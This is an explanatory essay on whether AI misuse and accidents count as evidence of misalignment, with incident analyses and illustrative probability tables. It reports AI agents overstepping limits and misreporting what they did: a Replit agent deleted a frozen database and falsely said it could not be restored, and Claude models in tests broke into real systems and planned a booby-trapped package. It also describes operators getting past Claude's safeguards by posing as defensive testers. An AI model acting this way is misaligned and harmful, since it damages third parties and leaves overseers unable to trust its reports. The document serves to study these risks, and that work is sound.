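# Whether AI misuse and accidents are warnings about misalignment

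## Misuse, accident and misalignment, and when one is evidence of another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm. Criminals use them to write fraudulent messages and attack computer networks. AI agents, which use tools such as code or websites to complete tasks in many steps, delete data and break into systems during tests. Chatbots and recommendation feeds have harmed some of their users. Misalignment is a different concern, mostly about the future. An AI system may pursue aims, or use means, that its developers and users did not intend, and if it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it. Advocates of stronger safety measures often treat today's harms as early warnings of that danger. Skeptics attribute the same events to crime, poor engineering or bad product design. Each side can be right about different events, and telling those events apart requires definitions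 and some arithmetic.

### The three categories

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system to do wrong. A fraudster, for example, might have a chatbot write to pensioners in the name of their bank. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, whether caused by error, bad design, careless deployment or misalignment. A hospital's booking software might read 3/4 as 3 April when the clerk meant 4 March, and cancel a day of appointments. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A programmer might ask an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might delete the failing tests and report success.

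These categories overlap. Misuse and accident are kinds of harm, distinguished by whether a person intended it. Misalignment is a property of the system, which may exist before any harm occurs and may cause an accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws the lines a little differently, separating misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. By this definition, the booking software made a mistake and the agent that deleted the tests was misaligned.

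Real cases are harder to sort. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports of harm from AI, reprints the account of Scott Shambaugh. He is a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected code submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent's blog then carried an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, supervised only by replies of five to ten words. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole.

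Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He cited 59 hours of continuous activity and research too fast for a person to do by hand as evidence of autonomy. The evidence was limited because the operator could not be verified, nobody outside had full activity logs, and the operator took six days to speak up. If the agent acted alone, the article was misalignment, since neither the operator nor the companies that made the models had asked for an attack. It was also an accident caused by careless deployment. If the operator ordered the article, it was misuse. Shambaugh thought the answer mattered little to the public, because an agent that drifts into harassment by itself also shows how easily someone could produce the same behaviour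 on purpose.

### Where misalignment falls in the incident records

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts reported harms by how they came about and has no category for misalignment. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

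| Mechanism | What it means | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | Users turn a system to harm against its developer's intentions | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Harm follows from a cyberattack on the system | Prompts that break through a chatbot's safeguards |
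| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | Arkansas software that miscalculated home care for over 19% of recipients |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising a system fail to catch or overrule its errors | Reviewers who accepted results from software that had flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone deploys it | Starbucks scheduling software that left staff with erratic hours |

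Most misalignment would fall under AI failures, which Hoffmann defines broadly as behaviour that developer, deployer and user generally did not expect. She includes chatbots that threatened their users. But the category is a loose fit. An agent that deletes failing tests reaches the result that its instructions seemed to reward, so it has not malfunctioned in the way the Arkansas software did. Some cases would be closer to integration harm, where a system causes damage as a side effect of doing what its makers built it to do.

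So the 89 AI failures among the 200 sampled incidents are not a count of misaligned systems. They include racially skewed predictions of reoffending and wrongful arrests that followed from faulty facial recognition. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had misused a system or a developer had built it to harm. She also warns that the database depends on journalists and so over-represents whatever catches their attention. She finds that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and much of the record concerns narrow, single-purpose software. The fear of misalignment is mainly about capable, general systems.

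The US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cyber defence (CISA) have since defined a category closer to misalignment, the control incident. Their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), applies the term when one or more highly capable agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits of their task or the measures that keep them under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden prompt does not count as the main cause. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into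 the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. The definition does not consider motive, so an agent that accidentally uses access an engineer left open by mistake may count. This makes the category practical for regulators but ambiguous as evidence of misalignment.

### Whether to keep the distinction

Some researchers would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he offered as a provocation, Ngo (2024) argued that the distinction suits tools but not agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to go and do something by itself. After that, it behaves much like an agent that took the same course unprompted.

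Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment call for much of the same technical work. Monitoring for misbehaving models is much like monitoring for malicious users. A model that behaves well until a certain input changes its behavior is similarly hard to detect whether the cause is a concealed goal or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards, because in each case an input leads a model to do something bad.

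Ngo's governance argument is that each label covers situations that may need opposite policies. Openly released models look dangerous if terrorists are likely to build bioweapons with AI, but they may help defenders if the likely builders are states, which will have AI anyway. A misaligned system on one obscure server is also a different problem from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo would instead speak of misaligned coalitions, groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He argued that people working against such a group usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

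Others had already criticized these terms. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, classified disasters by who wanted them, but doubted that this helps in particular scenarios. For instance, she thought AI would likely give some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. In that scenario, nobody has to want the damage, and the AI may do exactly what its owners ask. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" makes an obvious and neglected risk sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, when most of the people involved are only accepting some risk for a large personal gain.

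Ngo's proposal is useful for planning defences, but it has a drawback even there. Shah and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They keep the categories because the remedies depend on which actor has bad intent. Developers counter misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous capabilities, but checking customers' identities does nothing about a model whose own aims have gone wrong. For that, they try to train better aims into the model and then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed.

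Treating misuse and misalignment as one danger also hides a conflict between preventing one and preventing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that more faithfully serves whoever instructs it will also more faithfully serve someone with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment without this added risk is possible in principle, but a developer who doesn't distinguish the two dangers has no reason to look for it.

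Setting aside how an incident began, as Ngo would, loses the most when the question is what the incident proves, because its beginning then matters most. An attack that a person ordered is evidence of what the agent can do, whereas the same attack without an order is evidence of what the agent tends to do.

### What an incident can reveal

Capability is what a system can do when it or its user tries, and propensity is how likely it is to do something without being told to. An incident can reveal either one, as well as weak safeguards and how well companies and governments respond. The same incident may be strong evidence about one of these and worthless as evidence about another.

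Misuse is mostly evidence of capability and weak safeguards. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write working malware, the model had the skill and its refusals failed. Shah and colleagues test for these separately. They first ask whether a model without protections could do serious harm, then have a team attack the protections. Neither result is much evidence about the model's propensity to cause harm, since the criminal or the tester supplied the aim.

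Evidence that models are prone to misalignment must show behaviour that nobody instructed and how often it occurs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that its researchers found in public posts and judged to show misaligned behaviour, such as scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that nobody set. The count rose 4.9-fold, and the incidents also grew as a share of negative posts about AI, from 0.04% in the first month to 0.17% in the last, so general grumbling about AI does not explain the rise. The researchers say that models may have become more prone to scheming, people may have used agents more, or users may have become better at noticing and documenting it. No one can separate these causes without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a review of incidents disclosed by developers and others, has the same problem.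 Of its sources, only a report by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, gives a total from which to calculate a rate, and OpenAI cautions that its own disclosures do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government and, in October, to the public. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The episode is some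 evidence about the model's propensities, and the response to it is evidence about whether people would notice a worse incident in time. The evidence about the response is mixed, because Anthropic disclosed the episode but the rules for reporting came after it.

An incident with one system is also weak evidence about the next unless the two share whatever made the failure possible. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past incidents to assess new AI products, emphasizes which common features enable a failure and which differences change its likelihood or consequences. If a system hid a mistake because its prompt was badly worded, the incident is a poor guide to a system with better prompts. But if the cause was a training method that rewards looking successful, later systems trained the same way share it.

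### How much an incident should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the event is no evidence either way, however bad it was. To update a belief, a person expresses it as odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

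The example starts with someone who is 20% confident that misalignment is a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. All the figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Event | Probability if misalignment is a serious danger | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to write a scam | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
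| An agent oversteps its task | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 27% |
| An agent hides what it did | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 56% |

Counting cases gives the same answers. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with misalignment a serious danger in 200 of them. An agent hides its actions in 100 of those 200 worlds and in 80 of the other 800. Someone who learns of such concealment must be in one of those 180 worlds, of which 100, or about 56%, are dangerous. Learning of the scam leaves the probability of danger at 20%, because criminals would use AI to write scams in either kind of world. Learning that an agent overstepped changes it only a little, because clumsy agents overstep too.

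The later sections dispute these inputs. Skeptics who trace incidents to operators and hasty engineering would put the 0.1 for concealment much higher, and at 0.5 the event would not be evidence either way. Treating ten reports of overstepping as independent would raise the 20% to about 94%, which is absurd if all ten come from one model with one flaw. The method must also count evidence against misalignment, so on the table's figures, a thorough search that found no concealment should lower the 20% to about 12%.

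The mistake most relevant to news reports is ignoring how many times a system has run. If a harmless bug makes an agent misreport its actions once in 100,000 runs, at least one such case is all but certain over a million runs, whether or not misalignment is dangerous. The likelihood ratio for a single anecdote therefore falls towards 1. Only the rate of such cases can then distinguish a world where misalignment is dangerous from one where it isn't, and the records don't include that rate.

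The ratio can shift with the explanation even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Deviant Machines* follows a group of incidents in which Anthropic's models affected outside parties during hacking exercises. In July 2026 the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. But a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. In September Anthropic concluded that its analysis had been biased towards the answer it gave, although nobody had changed their mind about which models did what.

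## What deliberate misuse shows about AI capabilities

When an AI system successfully does harmful work for a criminal or a spy, this shows that a misaligned system with the same capabilities would have the skill to cause the same harm. That is evidence against the view, held by some people, that a misaligned system would make too many mistakes to do much damage. But it applies only to the work the system did by itself, and in most known cases people did the rest.

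### Capability as one factor of three

A misaligned system causes a particular harm only if it is able to, it tries, and nobody stops it. The chance of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(attempts it) × P(not stopped)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. P(attempts it) is the chance that a capable system tries, and P(not stopped) is the chance that people fail to stop a capable system that is trying. The figures in the table are illustrative.

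| Situation | P(capable) | P(attempts it) | P(not stopped) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report of misuse | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| After misuse shows the skill | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% |
| After misuse, if the system would never try | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

An eightfold rise is large, but it can't happen again, because even complete certainty that the system is capable would only raise the estimate from 2% to 2.5%. Later reports of the same skill therefore add little. The rise also doesn't settle an argument about motives. A skeptic who puts P(attempts it) at 0.0005 instead of 0.05 goes from 0.0025% to 0.02%, which is also an eightfold rise but leaves the skeptic's estimate a hundred times lower than the advocate's.

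A report of misuse changes P(capable) only if it shows a skill that somebody doubted AI had, and nobody doubts that a chatbot can write a plausible email. The change also depends on which capability is in question. Escaping a developer's control might take money, computers to run on and months without anyone noticing, so a criminal's successful use of AI to break into a small company's network could push P(capable) close to 1 for break-ins and leave it almost unchanged for escape.

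A criminal and a misaligned system also face different obstacles. The criminal has to get past the model's refusals, which would hardly stop a model acting on its own bad aims. But the criminal supplies the accounts, servers and money and chooses the victim, all of which a misaligned system would have to do itself.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign run largely through Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

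The human operators chose the targets and built the software framework around Claude, which divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. To get past the model's training against harmful behavior, they posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. After that they mostly gave approvals, deciding when to go from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move further in, and which data to take.

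Claude did most of the work between those decisions. It surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, citing the pace and pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second. Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated the percentage from this evidence.

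Even if the percentage is right, it does not measure independence. Choosing targets and building the framework are not tactical work, and the campaign could not have happened without them. Anthropic is also unclear about how much of the persistence came from the model. It says Claude kept track of operations over several days, but also that the framework stored the state of the attack and moved the attack from one phase to the next. If ordinary software written by people kept the campaign on course, the campaign is weaker evidence about whether the model could have done so alone.

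Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A misaligned system would have had the same problem, with no one to check its results.

Security practitioners objected that they could not check Anthropic's account either. The report has no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organizations search their own networks for the same attackers. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor established companies,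 were playing him. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that some specialists questioned how autonomous the operation had been.

Anthropic was the only party with the logs, it sells the model, and it recommends AI for defense in the same report. These are good reasons to distrust the precise figure, but weaker reasons to think that the campaign didn't happen or that the model did little, since a company gains nothing obvious from announcing that spies tricked its product. Anthropic also claims that the case probably reflects how other companies' leading models behave, which goes beyond its evidence because Anthropic could see only how Claude was used.

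One unaided success is enough to show that something is possible. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, raises another objection, that a few successes among dozens of attempts hardly suggest a dangerous new capability. But a low success rate mainly affects P(not stopped), and it is hard to call this rate low without knowing how often human teams get into comparable organizations.

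The campaign is almost no evidence about P(attempts it). The operators needed a false story to get the model to take part, which suggests that it might have refused an honest request. Persistent activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, and the company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. This is modest evidence that a developer can notice such activity on its own service, though Anthropic did so only after the attackers had got into some of their targets.

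### AI-run attacks in 2026

A year later Google reported a case with less human involvement and firmer evidence. Its threat intelligence group found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents working together. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system continuously compared software before and after security updates to identify the flaw each update fixed. It could then write an attack for that flaw and launch it against sites that had not yet updated, without a person approving any step. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operators spoke Russian. Victim data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

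The case is better documented than GTG-1002 in one respect: investigators had the attackers' own machine, including its software, configuration and stolen data, whereas Anthropic had only a record of how the attackers used Claude. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi*, a Polish account of Google's findings, describes the whole sequence from finding a flaw to stealing data as automatic. Business Standard describes only the finding and exploiting of flaws that way, and treats the tools for later stages as scripts that could support further activity. The narrower claim is safer, because a script on a server does not show whether a person or an AI started it.

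Either way, exploit_agent removed the approval that GTG-1002's operators gave before each attack, but someone still built the system, connected it to its models and left it running. The flaws it looked for were ones that a software company had just fixed. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the basic methods have not changed and that criminals still rely on stolen passwords and out-of-date systems. Google says the new tools "trade stealth for velocity", meaning that they are fast but leave obvious traces. That is a serious weakness in a system that would need to avoid notice, although Google's researchers expect the tools to improve.

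Some of exploit_agent's models ran on the operators' own machines. This matters for P(not stopped), because Anthropic could end GTG-1002's access by banning accounts, but models run this way need no account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent models that anyone can download matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

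Other cases from the autumn show that the amount of work humans do in these attacks still varies. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation that automatically searched at least 19 organizations, most of them in Japan, for weaknesses in October. The operation kept a separate evidence log for each organization in an identical format, which investigators at the security company TrendAI took as a sign of a structured, automated process. They could not identify the AI models used. In two separate cases that TrendAI investigated, a human hacker used AI mainly to plan and to write tools faster. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft policy director, told NDTV that attackers use AI for speed and scale once they are inside a system, and that even state-backed groups' use of AI is still far from matching the best human hackers.

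*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker of published reports, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. It classes 25 as run by the AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as cases where AI assisted a person. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). These counts can't be turned into success rates, because the tracker includes only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up. The most automated attacks are also the most newsworthy, but the rise from 2025 to 2026 is hard to explain by publicity alone.

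### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud is much more common than AI-run hacking, but official figures on it do not isolate what AI contributed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints with some reference to AI and $893 million in associated losses. These make up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing. This was the first edition to count AI-related complaints, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

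The $893 million is the total that victims lost in those cases, not the extra amount that AI helped criminals take. Some of the victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam. The figure also depends on victims knowing or suspecting that AI played a part. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, while losses to investment scams of every kind came to more than $8 billion. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the difference would also appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

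The kinds of fraud in this total differ greatly in what they show about AI capability. Voice cloning has received a lot of attention because of "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams in 2025. In a typical case, a person picks the victim, finds a recording, decides what the voice will say and collects the money, while the software turns the script into a familiar voice. The software needs no plan and no memory of the previous call, so its success is little evidence that an AI system could pursue an aim by itself.

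In an investment scam, the criminal wins a stranger's trust over weeks, shows invented profits, answers doubts and picks the moment to ask for more money. The FBI attributes the cryptocurrency version, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, mostly to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. The scams used to require many workers because someone had to keep up a convincing conversation with each victim. Scammers now use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. If a model can keep a false story consistent and adapt it to a suspicious listener, it has skills that a misaligned system would need to mislead the people supervising it. The scams are evidence of these skills only to the extent that models conducted the conversations without a person choosing or editing the replies, and the complaints don't show how often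 that happened.

Controlled experiments can at least separate the model's contribution from the criminal's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. They were still 4.1 points behind after another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them.

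The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. So the experiments show that the AI overwhelms people with material, and there is little sign that it is especially skilled at manipulation. An overseer who sets the pace and checks the claims would be harder to sway than these participants, who mostly failed to notice falsehoods.

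In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21. Persuading people to give away money is closer to fraud than changing their opinions is, but part of a pound is far less than a person's savings. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on giving was undetectable by four and a half months.

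Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Their experiments support that concern only for P(capable), and only in short text conversations with strangers who had agreed to take part.

### Real attacks compared with controlled tests

The same separation is possible for hacking. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step route from a first foothold to complete takeover, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos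 Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation, based on industrial systems, that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of The Last Ones on average.

AISI knows how many times each model tried in these tests, what it started with and that no person stepped in to correct it. The incident reports lack this information. GTG-1002 broke into real organizations about seven months before any model finished the simulation alone. The comparison is loose because the group did not have to complete the same 32 steps, but it suggests how much a weaker model can do when people choose its targets and catch its errors. A misaligned system would not have that help,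 so the simulation is the better guide for estimating P(capable).

AISI's test is imperfect. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test did not cover choosing a victim or getting in from outside. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Real incidents provide some evidence on what the test left out. Exploit_agent got into live websites from outside, though evidently not quietly, and GTG-1002's targets had real defenses, which seem to have protected most of them.

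The tests can also understate what a model can do. In AISI's tests, scores were still rising when models reached the limit on how much text they could process in an attempt. A model that stalls may have lost track of a long plan rather than lacked hacking skill. This distinction matters for misalignment because better planning, unlike better hacking skill, would help a system with almost any harmful project.

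Evidence about AI capabilities also needs a date because those capabilities are changing quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI cautions that its test set has few long tasks and that it cannot yet tell whether the faster pace will last. Even at the slower pace, Claude's invented findings in September 2025 are weak evidence about what a model would get wrong a year later.

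For a harm that requires only breaking into a small, neglected network, 0.8 now looks like a cautious value for P(capable). For a harm that requires a system to stay hidden from skilled defenders who are looking for it, a value near 0.1 could still be reasonable, because neither the criminals' tools nor AISI's simulations have shown that skill. Evidence about P(attempts it) has to come from behavior that nobody ordered, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

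## What agent mishaps show about AI behaviour

When an agent does damage that nobody ordered, how much this reveals about P(attempts it) depends on why the agent did it. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old files from a shared folder, and the agent deletes the client records. It may have mistyped a path, taken "old" to mean anything from before last year, or seen a notice forbidding deletion and gone ahead because it needed the space. In any of these cases, it may also have reported that all went well. The company loses the same records each time, but a better model would probably not mistype the path, whereas an agent that ignores notices or hides losses becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

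### Four kinds of mishap

| Kind of mishap | What the agent did | Record that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Tried to do what the user wanted and failed | Logs show actions that don't fit the agent's own plan, or a plan that could not work |
| Misunderstood instructions | Carried out its plan with a wrong idea of what the user allowed or what was real | The prompt is false or leaves out the limit, and the agent stops when someone corrects it |
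| Knowingly exceeding permission | Acted outside a limit that its instructions or its own reasoning contained | The agent repeats the action in new runs that state the limit plainly |
| Concealment | Kept a person from learning what it had done | The agent's report differs from the logs, and the agent had the information that it left out |

An agent acts "knowingly" here if its instructions, or the reasoning it generated before acting, contained the information that the action was off limits. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

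Concealment should be assessed separately because an agent can hide an honest error as easily as deliberate overreach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives each case two scores in its online catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). The overreach score measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and the deception score measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

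Logs of tool use and network traffic show what an agent did. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that an agent's fluent explanation of its conduct can't replace them. The reasoning a model writes before acting is the best available evidence of what it believed, but it may not reflect what caused the action. Reruns are the most informative evidence. Investigators can put the same model in the same situation fifty times, then change one thing, such as adding a sentence that forbids the action. If that sentence ends the behaviour, the agent had probably misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

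According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, developers would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR admits that this could take weeks or months. Most public accounts of mishaps include, at best, logs and some stated reasoning.

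### Destructive errors in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Although he had told it to change nothing, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked for an explanation, it replied that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Lemkin found that the agent had made up user records as well.

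The agent's claim that it panicked is very weak evidence, because the model generated it after the event for a user who was asking for a confession, and people usually explain such things by saying they panicked. The freeze is better evidence. Lemkin had stated it repeatedly, so the agent probably knew it was exceeding its permission, unless the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was still processing. The agent's false claim about restoring the data could have been concealment or ignorance of Replit's recovery tool. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This was good engineering, and it supports the skeptics' view that the agent should never have had that access. It prevents the damage but doesn't explain why the agent ignored the freeze.

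AI agents can lose instructions partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without her approval and did not stop when she messaged it from her phone. Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent that has run out of room replaces its conversation so far with a summary. She said the size of her inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, the agent was following the instructions it still had.

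Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a case from November 2026 in which two agents made by xAI tried 31 times in five days to open the email, calendars and other accounts of staff at NewCore, a security company. One employee turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon. The bot said it would stop offering, but tried again the next morning. When asked about this, it denied having made any requests. NewCore's gateway, which requires a person to approve each request, blocked all 31.

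The fault lay with a feature that xAI had switched on by default and that ran regardless of what users told the bot, though the incident looks like defiance followed by a lie. xAI told NewCore that the requests came from this feature, which checks connected accounts in the background without waiting for a message. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, NewCore also noted that the bot had no record of what it had done. The bot's denial was false, but it was not concealment if the chat had no access to the background activity.

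The same article describes complaints inside Meta about its agent, Muse. One employee realized that Muse had reminded them to answer a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although they had not knowingly given it access. Meta called such cases isolated and attributed several of them to hallucination, in which a model makes things up. But hallucination would hardly explain a reminder about a real message. A log of the apps Muse opened would show whether it had accessed Signal.

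People who manage company systems tend to blame these mishaps on agents failing to understand unwritten rules. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine. He says such a system is optimizing for finishing the task and doesn't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. This is a plausible explanation for most of these cases, but an agent that puts finishing the task ahead of unstated limits still fits the definition of misalignment, whether or not it has any other aim.

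### Oversteps during tests

Accidents in tests should be easier to classify than accidents at work, because the testers wrote the instructions and kept the logs. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 runs, the company found six in which a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organizations in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

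The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target in four runs and found a real company of the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Its reasoning noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package.
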